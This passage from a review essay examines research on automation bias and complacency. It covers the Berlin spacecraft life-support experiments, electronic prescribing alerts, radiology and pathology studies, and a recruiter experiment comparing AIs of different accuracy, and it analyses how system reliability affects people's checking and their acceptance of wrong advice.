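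Moray and Inagaki (2000) argued that people should rarely check a system that rarely fails, because every check takes time from something else. To prove that someone who missed a failure was complacent, a researcher must therefore work out how much that person should have checked and show that they checked less. According to *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009), Moray later objected that talk of complacency blames operators for problems that often lie in the system's design.

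The table gives simplified versions of the three sets of predictions.

| What happens | Attention to other tasks | Trust and learned carelessness | Rational sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other tasks disappear | Checking rises sharply | Little change | Checking rises because it costs less |
| The system keeps working | Little change | Checking keeps falling | Checking falls to a suitable level and stays there |
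| The system fails once | Little change | Checking rises, then falls as trust returns | Checking rises as far as the failure changes the person's estimate of reliability |
| Each check becomes harder | Checking falls | Little change | Checking falls |

### Attention to other tasks

Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) recorded where air traffic controllers looked while they used an aid that warned of conflicts between aircraft. When the aid failed to flag a conflict, the controllers who missed it had looked at the radar less. This doesn't explain why they looked less. They may have been busy, trusted the aid or sensibly judged a conflict unlikely. Any of these could have produced the same eye movements.

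Taking the other tasks away is a better test. In the 1993 study by Parasuraman and colleagues, people who had only gauges to monitor caught nearly every failure, however reliable the automation was. This result is hard to explain by trust alone, but it fits rational sampling, because people with nothing else to do give up almost nothing by watching the gauges.

Time pressure should have much the same effect as extra tasks. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, people comparing faces relied more on automated face recognition when they had less time, but they were not significantly more likely to accept its errors. Wrong advice lowered their accuracy by 44% under high time pressure, 45% under medium pressure and 31% under low pressure. The system made only two errors at each level of pressure, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

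The attention explanation also doesn't explain why people neglect the more reliable system in particular. Onnasch and colleagues tracked the eye movements of students who all had the same tasks. Those with the best alarms spent less time looking at the gauges, so they must have learned something about their alarms.

### Measuring how much people check

Researchers at the Berlin Institute of Technology responded to Moray and Inagaki's challenge by recording what people looked at before they accepted advice. Engineering students supervised a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. When a valve or sensor failed, an aid normally raised an alarm, named the cause and suggested a repair. The students could check the diagnosis by clicking on tank levels, flow meters and graphs, which each appeared for ten seconds. Meanwhile, they had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on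 an icon whenever it appeared.

The readings stayed hidden until a student clicked on them, so the researchers knew which ones each student had opened. They compared these with a list of the readings that mattered for each diagnosis, so they could measure complacency even when the aid was right.

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) used this method to test training on 24 people. During training, the aid gave some of them wrong diagnoses, while the others were only told that it could fail. The first group later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly. Still, 21% of all participants accepted a wrong diagnosis in the main session, and these people had generally checked less than the rest.

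In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, also published in 2008, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey used a different kind of failure in training. For half of the students, the aid missed two of ten training faults and diagnosed the others correctly. For the other half, it made no errors during training, although the researchers warned both groups that it could fail. In the main session, the aid missed the 10th and 13th of 14 faults and misdiagnosed the last.

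Students who had experienced misses in training were more watchful when the aid was silent. They opened about 19 readings a minute, compared with 14 in the other group. When the aid first missed a fault, 18% of them overlooked it too, compared with 80% of the other group. For the second missed fault, the rates were 18% and 22%, so the other group had apparently learned to be more watchful after a single failure.

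The training didn't affect how the students treated diagnoses. Both groups checked them about equally thoroughly, and 17 of the 23 students analyzed (74%) accepted the wrong diagnosis. Parasuraman and Manzey's review reports 18 of 24, apparently including a student the researchers had excluded for not following instructions.

People therefore seem to learn which part of an aid is unreliable. Bahner and colleagues also describe the reverse result, in which wrong diagnoses during training did not make people check more while the aid was silent. This favours rational sampling over a general loss of trust, since a missed alarm is little evidence that a diagnosis is wrong. But in several other experiments, people who had experienced false alarms also relied less on the system's silence. The results may differ because alarms and silences come from the same detector, whereas detecting a fault and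 diagnosing it are separate jobs.

The gap between 21% and 74% is large for two experiments with such similar tasks, and training can't account for all of it. Even if half of the 24 people in the first experiment had the more effective training and none of them accepted the wrong diagnosis, at most five of the other 12 did (42%), which is still well below 74%. Both experiments were small and tested each person on only one wrong diagnosis, so chance may explain part of the gap.

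### Looking without seeing

In the missed-alarm experiment, students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had opened an average of 49% of the relevant readings for the first nine faults, compared with 89% for those who rejected it. Most of the errors therefore look like ordinary complacency. But about one in five of the students who accepted the diagnosis had opened every reading needed to tell that it was wrong.

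In the first experiment of *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), 42 students used an aid that diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then got one wrong. Eighteen of the students (43%) accepted the wrong diagnosis, and 11 of them had opened all the readings needed to check it. Of the 14 students who worked without an aid, 13 identified the same fault correctly. The results did not differ significantly between aids that only diagnosed faults, aids that also listed what to do, and aids that carried out the repair themselves.

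The timings suggest that students who accepted the diagnosis looked at the readings without taking them in. They spent no longer on each reading than they had for earlier faults, whereas students who rejected the diagnosis spent longer, presumably because they noticed that something didn't fit. Manzey and colleagues call this a "looking-but-not-seeing" effect, and compare it to an earlier experiment in which pilots looked at an indicator of the automation's current mode but still got the mode wrong.

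Time per reading is more informative here than total decision time. In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, physicians took longer to decide with some kinds of explanation when a medical AI was less reliable. They may have been checking more or finding the advice harder to understand.

In a second experiment, the researchers stopped the simulation as soon as each of 88 students had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, and asked what they had seen. Eleven had accepted it, and six of these had not opened all the necessary readings. Of the other five, four could not correctly recall what had been on the screen. Three of those four said the nitrogen flow was normal, as it would have been if the aid had been right, but it was much too low. Only one of the 11 knew that the readings contradicted the aid, and he couldn't give a clear reason for following it.

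By contrast, only four of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis failed to recall all the necessary readings they had checked. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey had already reported this experiment in *Misuse of automation* (2010), so the two papers are not independent evidence.

The students answered these questions after making their decision, so some may have inferred the nitrogen flow from the diagnosis. Others may have misread the gauge because the aid had led them to expect a normal value. Manzey and colleagues consider such a bias unlikely because the students were well trained and the contradiction was unmistakable. Yet three people made the same mistake in the aid's favour, as one would expect if the diagnosis had influenced what they saw. In either case, very few of these students weighed the evidence and then sided with the aid.

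None of the three explanations easily accounts for this. Someone who has opened a reading has already spent most of the time that checking takes, so neither other tasks nor a sensible wish to save time would obviously lead them to ignore it. The attention explanation can account for it if understanding a reading takes effort while clicking on it becomes a habit. After 18 checks that found nothing wrong, people may keep clicking without making the effort to understand what they see. If so, software that forced people to open every reading would increase clicks but might not prevent many errors.

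### How much checking is enough?

The Berlin experiments answer part of Moray and Inagaki's objection, because the researchers observed incomplete checks directly instead of inferring them from missed failures. But they judged participants against a standard of full verification, which is the best policy only if checks take little effort or errors have serious consequences.

Suppose a check always reveals whether a recommendation is wrong. It is worth making if:

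(1 − reliability) × cost of accepting a wrong recommendation > cost of the check

| Reliability of the aid | Checking pays if accepting a wrong recommendation costs more than |
|---|---|
| 60% | 2.5 checks |
| 90% | 10 checks |
| 99% | 100 checks |
| 99.7% | 333 checks |

In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, the aid was wrong in one of 19 diagnoses. If a check took ten seconds, checking every diagnosis would have taken 190 seconds and prevented one wrong repair. A wrong repair wasted at least 60 seconds, and the student then had to control the system by hand until a correct repair was complete. Whether this was worse than losing 190 seconds depends on how much the student cared about protecting a simulated oxygen supply. Checking would be worthwhile on a real spacecraft, but students in the laboratory who skipped a few checks may have used their time sensibly, even though the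 researchers had told them to check the diagnoses.

The students did seem to save effort in some of their checking. Over the three blocks with the aid, they opened fewer of the readings that were useful but not essential, but still opened about 93% of the essential ones. They also checked less when checking was harder. They completed 98% of the necessary steps when two readings were enough, but 91% when they also had to intervene in the system to tell two possible faults apart.

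These results cast some doubt on the lower scores in the missed-alarm experiment. The researchers scored students on all the relevant readings, and students opened 60% of them on average. Some students may have skipped only readings they didn't need, which would count as complacency under that standard but not under a stricter one.

Habit may also have played a part. For the hardest faults, students whose aid made the repairs itself completed fewer steps than the others. They mostly opened the readings but skipped the interventions, perhaps because they no longer intervened in the system after a diagnosis.

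Two earlier results are harder to reconcile with rational sampling. In the 1993 study, people used to constant automation still missed more malfunctions after it was switched off, when they no longer had a reason to neglect the gauges. In the 2019 experiment with several displays, participants did not concentrate on the least reliable one.

To test Moray and Inagaki's argument fairly, researchers would need to set a financial penalty for each wrong repair and vary how long a check takes. They could then calculate the best amount of checking and compare it with what people do. The Berlin students received a fee for completing the study, so they had no financial reason to work out how much checking was best.

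### Trust after a failure

Trust and poor monitoring often go together. *Effect of Reliability, Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2025) found that when an automated car was more reliable, drivers in a simulator trusted it more but were less aware of what was happening around them. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, people who accepted more of an AI's wrong advice were also more willing to trust AI in healthcare, with a correlation of .35. Neither result shows that trust caused the poorer monitoring, and Bailey and Scerbo found a link between trust and monitoring only when they pooled their experiments.

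The second experiment by Manzey and colleagues is more useful because it measured trust and checking over time. The researchers divided 88 students into four groups of 22. The aid gave either five or 20 correct diagnoses before a wrong one at the end, and in two of the groups it also gave a wrong diagnosis at the start.

That early error sharply reduced trust, which the students rated on a ten-point scale. The researchers estimate that it took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for a single wrong one. Even then, these students trusted the aid less than students who had not yet seen it fail.

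Students who had experienced the early error opened 97.4% of the necessary readings over the whole session, compared with 92.0% for students who had not, and they kept this up as their trust returned. Students who had seen only correct diagnoses trusted the aid more over the first three blocks, but their checking did not decline significantly. The results of this experiment do not fit the trust explanation, which predicts that checking will fall as trust rises.

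The early error also seems to have reduced commission errors. Two of the 44 students who had experienced it (5%) accepted the final wrong diagnosis, compared with nine of the 44 who had not (20%). The published test gives p < .03, but an exact test, which suits small numbers better, gives about .05. Wrong diagnoses during training also increased checking in the experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, which makes the result more believable.

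The number of correct diagnoses before the wrong one made no significant difference. Six of 44 students accepted the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and five of 44 did so after 20. Learned carelessness predicts more errors after the longer run. However, the longer session lasted only two hours, and people who use an aid at work may become careless over months or years.

### How people learn a system's reliability

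To check a system at the right rate, people need to know roughly how often it fails. Experience is a poor guide when failures are rare. Someone who uses a 99.7% reliable system for 100 cases has a 74% chance of seeing no failures, but a 97% reliable system would also get through 100 cases without a failure about one time in 20. A user who has seen no failures in 100 cases therefore can't tell which of the two systems they have, even though one fails ten times as often as the other.

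Small changes are also hard to detect. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* examined whether people had reported a decline after 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 trials. A fall in reliability from 90% to 85% adds, on average, one error in 20 trials and five in 100. Chance often adds one error in 20 trials and occasionally adds five in 100, so even someone who recorded every error would sometimes be unsure whether reliability had fallen.

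A simple formula can indicate how much weight a single failure deserves. Laplace's rule of succession estimates an unknown failure rate from a short record as:

(failures seen + 1) / (cases seen + 2)

The rule treats every failure rate as equally likely at first. The table applies it to the four groups in the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues.

| Diagnoses before the final one | Estimated risk that the next is wrong | Students who accepted the final wrong diagnosis |
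|---|---|---|
| 5 right | 14% | 6 of 22 |
| 1 wrong, then 5 right | 25% | 0 of 22 |
| 20 right | 5% | 3 of 22 |
| 1 wrong, then 20 right | 9% | 2 of 22 |

The students' errors fit neither prediction from these estimates: that the group with 20 right diagnoses would make the most errors, and that the group with five right ones would make fewer errors than the group with one wrong and 20 right. The groups are too small to be conclusive, and the estimates leave out the correct diagnoses that all students had seen while practising with the aid. Still, the pattern suggests that experiencing a failure affects people more than it should as statistical evidence. A vivid memory of being misled may keep someone more alert than a slightly lower estimate of reliability would.

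*The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (2026) distinguishes people's sensitivity to reliability from their calibration. People are sensitive if they give higher estimates for more reliable systems, and well calibrated if their estimates are close to the true figures. The study examines how both depend on how much experience people have with a system and how noticeable its errors are.

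The distinction matters because someone can rank two systems correctly and still misjudge how reliable each one is. Zhang and colleagues cite research in which people often underestimated the reliability of imperfect aids. The researchers suggest that errors make a disproportionate impression because people expect machines to be flawless. This might also explain why the students in Skitka's study underestimated their aid's reliability.

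Warning people about errors may affect their vigilance more than their estimates of how common the errors are. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of participants who had been warned reported noticing errors in an AI's advice, compared with 82% of those who had not. Among the people who noticed errors, those who had been warned estimated that 24% of the advice was wrong and the others estimated 21%, a difference that could be due to chance.

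### Different causes of "over-reliance"

Alberdi and colleagues argue that "over-reliance" and "complacency" are misleading labels because they suggest one cause where there may be several. They consider software that highlights suspicious features for a person to examine, and describe three ways it can lead to omission errors. People may search less thoroughly for features the software hasn't highlighted. They may give its highlighting more weight than its designers intended, for example by treating an unmarked feature as harmless. Or they may demand stronger evidence before acting on an unmarked feature.

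Demanding stronger evidence can be reasonable. Suppose a customs officer has time to open 50 bags a day and normally chooses the 50 that look most suspicious. New software highlights 20 other bags worth opening, so the officer has to leave 20 of the original 50 closed. The officer may find more contraband overall, but will miss some they would have found without the software. An experimenter who looked only at the bags the software did not highlight could easily mistake this for complacency.

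People can also make omission errors with software they don't trust. False alarms take time to dismiss, which leaves less time to search for anything the software has missed. Alberdi and colleagues also suggest that the mere presence of a computer may make people feel less responsible, as some people make less effort when working in a group. Their research on breast screening found that software could lead to errors even among users who said they distrusted it.

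The right remedy depends on the cause. For example, an employer might require people to record a provisional decision before seeing what the software has highlighted. This could help if they search less because they expect the software to point out anything important. It could make matters worse if they are short of time, and it might not help if they demand stronger evidence for features the software hasn't marked. Alberdi and colleagues based their account on their own case study and earlier research, and did not measure how much each cause contributes. An employer would therefore have to observe how people use the software before choosing a remedy.

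## Do the findings hold for clinicians and users of AI advice?

Clinicians and users of AI advice make both omission and commission errors, often at high rates. It is much less clear whether a more reliable system makes these errors more likely, because most experiments, like the one by Skitka and colleagues, test a system at only one level of reliability. One field experiment with recruiters did compare AIs of different accuracy.

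### Prescribing with faulty alerts

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), asked 120 senior medical students to prescribe for nine imaginary patients. Each patient had a list of three or eight medicines, one of them unsafe for that patient. For three patients, the prescribing software checked nothing. For another three, it raised an alert about the unsafe medicine. For the last three, it gave no warning about the unsafe medicine but raised a false alert about a safe one. The students could look up every medicine in a standard reference, and the researchers told them to believe the reference if it contradicted the software.

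| | No software | Software right | Software wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the unsafe medicine | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Left out a safe medicine | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

Faulty software therefore made students much worse at both tasks than having no software. The 8.3% are ignored alarms rather than omission errors, because the software had warned these students about the unsafe medicine.

Commission error rates with software ranged from 60% to 69%, depending on whether the case was simple or complex and whether the researchers interrupted the student. The lower figures in the abstract, 52% to 66%, are percentage-point increases over the cases without software.

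A single case could produce both kinds of error because the software made two mistakes in it. A student who trusted the software would prescribe the unsafe medicine and leave out the safe one. A wrong diagnosis often causes both errors too, since a doctor who treats a patient for the wrong disease usually leaves the real one untreated.

Pairing the missed warning with a false alert makes the omission errors harder to interpret. Some students may have stopped checking the prescription once they thought the false alert had identified its problem. If so, fewer than 78% of the students would have made these errors without the false alert. The researchers could have tested this by adding cases in which the software missed the unsafe medicine but raised no false alert.

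By a rough estimate from the table, the software would reduce errors overall if it were right in more than about two-thirds of cases. Students made about 57 errors per 100 cases without software, 14 when it was right and 142 when it was wrong. This estimate assumes that students would treat the software's output in the same way however reliable it was, which the experiment did not test. It also counts both types of error equally, although they are not equally harmful. An independent pharmacist rated most of the unsafe prescriptions as serious and one as potentially lethal.

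The students probably thought the software was much more reliable than it was, because the researchers had told them that its alerts were "highly accurate" but occasionally wrong. In fact, it was wrong in half of the cases it checked. The results may therefore apply more to software that people believe to be reliable than to software that is right half the time.

Lyell and colleagues warn that more accurate software could make clinicians less able to detect its failures, but they cite Bailey and Scerbo's flight simulations for this, not medical evidence. Unlike Bailey and Scerbo, they did not find that complexity increased errors. They suggest that their simple and complex cases may have been too similar in difficulty, since students without software missed nearly half of the unsafe medicines in both.

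### Mammograms and electrocardiograms

In breast screening, a specialist called a reader examines X-rays and decides whether to recall the patient for more tests. Detection software marks areas that might be cancerous. Alberdi and colleagues found that the software reduced some readers' errors on some cases but increased other errors. The averages in earlier studies, which had shown that such software helped or made no difference, could therefore be misleading. For example, if the software helps readers find ten cancers they would have missed but leads them to miss ten they would have found, the detection rate stays the same even though the software has caused ten omission errors.

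To guard against this, the screening procedure required readers to keep any decision to recall a patient that they had made before seeing the software's marks. But readers could get around the rule without breaking it, by waiting to see the marks before deciding on a doubtful case. They will probably be more tempted to wait as the software improves, because a missing mark will then be better evidence that an area is harmless.

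*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. The radiologists were given suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
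|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These gaps overstate the harm from wrong suggestions because they also include the benefit of right ones. Suppose inexperienced radiologists would have rated 60% of the mammograms correctly without suggestions. Wrong suggestions would then have lowered their accuracy by 40 percentage points, and right ones would have raised it by 20. The opening run of correct suggestions may also have made the radiologists less careful. In the spacecraft experiment by Manzey and colleagues, people who encountered an error at the start of the session accepted fewer wrong diagnoses at the end.

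Evidence from real patients suggests a lower rate of accepting wrong advice. *Black Box Warning*, an article about language models in the treatment of infectious diseases, describes a study of computer-read electrocardiograms. Clinicians accepted a quarter of the computer's wrong diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, and 10% of cases led to unnecessary treatment with heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners. Clinicians who know the patient may have more reasons to doubt a wrong diagnosis than participants who see only an image or a short case description.

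Language models can mislead doctors too. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians showed automation bias in their diagnoses when a recent model was wrong.

### Pathologists and the 7% figure

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 people who worked in pathology, most of them with over 15 years' experience. The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, then did so again at least two weeks later with an AI's estimates on the screen. They had ten seconds per image for half of the images. The estimates came from a real AI, which was highly accurate on only about half of the images.

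The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum that one kind of DNA test requires. In 38 of the 560 estimates made with the AI (7%), a pathologist who had been right without the AI switched to the wrong side, where the AI's estimate also fell. The study counted these cases as automation bias.

That 7% is a share of all estimates, including those for which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. The rate must be higher among cases where the AI was wrong and pathologists had been right on their own. If there were 100 such cases, for example, the AI misled pathologists in 38% of them.

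In another 29 cases, the AI led pathologists to correct a wrong judgement. By this measure, following the AI did slightly more harm than good, although the average error in their percentage estimates fell from about 14 points to 12. An AI can make estimates more accurate on average and still push some across a threshold that affects a patient's treatment.

Some of these changes might have happened without the AI, because pathologists often disagree about such images and may not give the same answer twice. Everyone worked alone first and with the AI second, so the study can't separate the AI's influence from ordinary variation between two attempts. The second estimates did move towards the AI's. In a statistical model of these estimates, the AI's figure had a weight of 0.44 and the pathologist's own first estimate had a weight of 0.55. When pathologists had only ten seconds, the two weights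 were almost equal.

Pathologists switched to the wrong side as often with a time limit as without one, in 19 cases each. But their estimates in these cases were off by an average of 28 points with the limit, compared with 19 without it. More experienced pathologists relied on the AI less.

### Reviews of the medical evidence

Rosbach and colleagues compare their 7% with the figures in a 2012 review by Goddard and colleagues, which reported that clinicians abandoned a correct judgement for a computer's wrong one in 6% to 11% of cases. These figures are comparable only if the studies in the review also calculated their rates as a share of all cases. Counting only abandoned correct judgements has the advantage of excluding people who would have been wrong anyway, but it also leaves out omission errors by people who never formed a judgement because they were waiting for an alert.

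Rosbach and colleagues also report that a review by Lyell and Coiera found that wrong computer advice made incorrect clinical judgements 26% more likely. If this is a relative increase, as such figures usually are, wrong advice would raise an error rate of 40% to about 50%. The effect was larger in the prescribing experiment, where faulty software made students 58% more likely to miss the unsafe medicine.

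In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) quote the conclusion of Lyell and Coiera's review that people made more errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. They infer that higher accuracy makes automation bias more likely. But the two kinds of automation differ in both the level and the constancy of their accuracy, and in the 1993 study it was constancy that mattered. The quoted conclusion is therefore weak evidence that more accurate medical software would cause more errors.

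### Cadets and the public

Kahn and colleagues also ran an experiment in which people decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 members of the public from nine countries. Both groups averaged about 22 years old, and everyone had attended university. Each person gave an answer, received advice from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change the answer. The advice was right about half the time.

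The analysis covers only the easier aircraft, for which people could check the advice against a guide. Cadets switched to an AI's wrong answer in 3.9% of trials, and the public in 9.0%. These percentages, like the pathologists' 7%, include trials in which the AI was right. When the researchers looked only at trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

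The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, but this figure is probably an artefact. Only half of the advice was correct, so the figure would mean that people rejected about 90% of the correct advice. The number of trials in the analysis is close to the number of all easier trials with AI advice, so the analysis seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the person's first answer. People who kept a correct first answer were apparently counted as having rejected the AI's advice.

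The cadets' advantage is more believable, though it may not come from their training in AI. They got 77% of the practice aircraft right, while the public got 52%, hardly better than guessing, and so had good reason to take advice. The researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five practice aircraft are a crude measure of skill. They also surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time many more people had used AI and seen its mistakes.

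People in the experiment heard either that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing" or that its testing was still in progress. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested, but the description made almost no difference to the public. This shows that cadets were readier to accept advice from an adviser they thought was reliable. It doesn't show how many more errors this caused, because the comparison combines right and wrong advice.

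### Other recent studies of AI advice

The tutors in *AI Knows Best?* (2025) also did somewhat better than members of the public who took part online. When the AI's label was wrong, tutors made the wrong decision 66% of the time and the public 75.5% of the time. Written reasons from the AI made people more likely to follow its mistakes, while highlighting the relevant text had no significant effect. Expertise seems to offer some protection in several fields, but these tutors were still a weak safeguard against the AI's errors.

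People may also follow wrong advice because they have nothing better to go on. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 questions on which an AI had little confidence in its answer. Participants adopted the AI's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. When they rejected a wrong suggestion, they found the right answer only 29% of the time. Participants who adopted wrong suggestions may often have had no information that contradicted the AI, so these are not clear cases of commission errors.

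In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an AI's advice was right 75% of the time in every condition, but participants saw it in different forms. They accepted 68% of the right advice and 56% of the wrong advice in one condition, and 77% and 65% in another. Both rates rose by about nine points, so the display mainly made people more willing to accept advice without changing how well they judged it.

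Participants in that study would have done better by always accepting the AI's advice. They rejected correct advice in 20.8% of trials and wrong advice in 9.7%, so they could have been right in at most 64% of trials, compared with 75% for the AI alone.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) describes a different kind of error. In five experiments, participants could decline to answer, but those with access to an AI almost never did, although its advice was usually wrong. They gave wrong answers instead and felt more confident. When the researchers rewarded accuracy, participants consulted the AI less and answered more accurately, but they still admitted ignorance far less often than people without AI access. Experiments without rewards may therefore overstate how readily people follow AI advice at work, where mistakes have consequences.

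The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that evidence of automation bias with generative AI has grown since the previous edition in January 2025. It attributes differences in the size of the bias to the task, the interface and how accountable people are, and does not mention the AI's accuracy. One of its main examples is a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's annotations. People corrected fewer of the AI's errors when corrections took extra effort, or if they viewed AI favourably. The first result fits the idea that people consider how much effort checking takes, although the extra effort here was in fixing errors rather than finding them.

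The report also cites evidence that people lose skill. In one clinical study, clinicians were about 6% worse at detecting tumours without AI after several months of working with it.

The table shows how often people followed wrong advice in these studies and what each percentage is a share of.

| Study | Wrong advice followed | Share of |
|---|---|---|
| Lyell and colleagues | 64% | Cases with a false alert |
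| Electrocardiogram study | 25% | Wrong diagnoses of atrial fibrillation |
| Rosbach and colleagues | 7% | All estimates made with the AI |
| Kahn and colleagues, cadets and public | 3.9% and 9.0% | All easier trials with AI advice |
| Same study, adjusted | 8.3% and 18.2% | Easier trials with wrong AI advice |
| *AI Knows Best?*, tutors and online participants | 66% and 75.5% | Questions on which the AI was wrong |
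| *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* | 61% | Low-confidence questions on which the AI was wrong |
| *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, two conditions | 56% and 65% | Trials in which the AI was wrong |

The lowest rates come from the two studies in which people first answered alone. These studies count only people who changed their minds, whereas the others can include people who would have made the same mistake without advice. Committing to an answer may also make people more resistant to wrong advice. Comparing these rates therefore gives little evidence about the effect of reliability.

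### Recruiters with better and worse AI

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua describes an experiment from the early 2020s that directly tested the effect of accuracy. He hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and decide which candidates to interview. He asked them to judge candidates only on mathematical ability, for which he had real test results. They received their usual hourly rate and a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

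Dell'Acqua randomly assigned the recruiters to work without AI or with one of three AIs, which were right about 75%, about 85% or almost 100% of the time. He told them how accurate their AI was. They reviewed four applications alone and eight with the AI, and learned after each one whether they had been right. They received no feedback on the remaining 32 applications. The results cover only those 32 and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

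His theory resembles the rational-sampling explanation. Suppose a recruiter can always find the right answer by investigating, but thinks this is worth the effort only if the AI's recommendation has more than a 10% chance of being wrong. If the AI is wrong 20% of the time, the recruiter investigates every candidate and makes no errors. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time, the recruiter accepts every recommendation and is also wrong 5% of the time. The recruiter therefore makes more errors with the better AI, although improving it further would reduce them again. The example depends heavily on the assumption that investigating always gives the right answer, but the recruiters without AI were right only 72% of the time.

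In the table, the accuracy and time for each AI group are the averages for recruiters without AI plus the differences that Dell'Acqua estimated.

| AI | Advice followed | Recruiters' accuracy | Time per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 72% | 20 seconds |
| About 75% accurate | 53% | 75% | 30 seconds |
| About 85% accurate | 74% | 74% | 19 seconds |
| Almost 100% accurate | 85% | 85% | 19 seconds |

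Recruiters with the 75% AI put in more effort, spending about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% AI. They did not open significantly more sections of the applications, so they seem to have spent the extra time thinking about much the same information. Similarly, in the spacecraft experiment by Manzey and colleagues, the time people spent on each reading was more revealing than the number of readings they opened.

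The effect on accuracy is much less certain. Dell'Acqua states in the abstract that recruiters with the better AI were less accurate, but the share of correct decisions differed by only about one percentage point, which could easily be chance (p = .5). The difference was close to the usual threshold for significance (p = .05 or .06) only on a ten-point scale that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it. The less accurate AI may therefore have improved recruiters' decisions less than it improved how well their confidence matched whether they were right.

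Dell'Acqua does not report how often recruiters followed wrong advice, but the averages allow a rough estimate. A recruiter who follows right advice is both following the AI and correct. With wrong advice, following the AI makes the recruiter incorrect and rejecting it makes the recruiter correct. The gap between the two averages therefore depends only on how recruiters treat wrong advice:

share of wrong advice followed = ½ + (share of all advice followed − accuracy) / (2 × (1 − reliability))

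By this estimate, recruiters followed about 48% of the wrong advice from the 85% AI and 5% of the wrong advice from the 75% AI. That would be a huge effect of reliability on commission errors, but the 5% is hard to believe. Recruiters who were right only 72% of the time alone would have had to reject nearly all of the AI's mistakes, even though Dell'Acqua had told them that it went wrong on close calls. They would also have rejected about 31% of its right advice. The estimate is consistent with recruiters following more wrong advice from the better AI, but the size of the difference should not be taken seriously.

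Dell'Acqua concludes that an employer may get better results from people by giving them a worse AI. For this task, the employer would have done better without the recruiters, since the 85% AI was right about 11 percentage points more often alone than with a recruiter. Even recruiters who knew that their AI was almost always right overrode it 15% of the time, and nearly all of those decisions were wrong. More experienced recruiters did worse than less experienced ones with this AI, but better with the 75% one, which made enough mistakes for their readiness to disagree to be useful.

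### Being told the accuracy or learning it

The recruiters were told their AI's accuracy as a percentage and also used it on eight practice cases. Eight cases are too few to learn much about accuracy, but they may have affected vigilance. A recruiter had about a 27% chance of seeing no errors in practice with the 85% AI, compared with 10% for the 75% AI. Some of the difference in effort may therefore come from having seen the AI fail, as in the experiments on training with faulty aids, rather than from the stated percentages.

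Two newer experiments that varied reliability partly support Dell'Acqua's findings. Gegoff and colleagues told participants that their aid was either more reliable or less reliable, while Zhang and colleagues had students learn from feedback after every trial. In both experiments, people gave wrong advice more weight when it came from the better aid, at least in some conditions. But neither experiment showed that the better aid made people less accurate overall.

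## Where is the evidence thin?

The evidence is weakest on systems that almost never fail and on wrong recommendations. Very reliable systems are hard to study because each person sees few failures. When someone misses one, it is also hard to tell whether they relied too much on the system or would have missed anything that happened so rarely.

### How many failures does an experiment need?

Suppose 20 people each encounter one failure and ten catch it. The detection rate is 50%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 27% to 73%. Researchers need about 93 people in each group to have an 80% chance of telling a true rate of 50% from one of 30%. They need almost 390 in each group to tell 50% from 40%.

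Foroughi, Devlin and colleagues (2023), in *Near-Perfect Automation*, asked 73 people to supervise three automated search feeds for 40 minutes. The automation made only two errors, a miss that 34% of participants caught and a false alarm that 67% caught. The interval around the 34% is wide, at about 24% to 46%. Everyone had the same near-perfect system, so we can't tell whether they would have done better if it had failed more often. Trust rose among people who did not detect the failures, presumably because the system seemed perfect to them.

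Researchers could wait for more failures, but this soon becomes impractical. The table assumes the MATB's usual pace of 96 malfunctions an hour.

| Reliability | Failures per 100 malfunctions | Time for one person to meet 20 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 87% | 13 | 1.6 hours |
| 98% | 2 | 10 hours |
| 99.7% | 0.3 | 69 hours |

Extra failures per person also add less information than they seem to, because some people are consistently more careful than others. A standard formula adjusts for this:

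equivalent independent observations = people × failures each / (1 + (failures each − 1) × ρ)

*Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025) provides enough data for a rough estimate of ρ, the correlation between one person's responses to different failures. In its experiment, 56 people in two groups each received eight wrong recommendations from an aid that suggested manoeuvres. If the groups were equally large, the spread between people implies a ρ of about 0.3.

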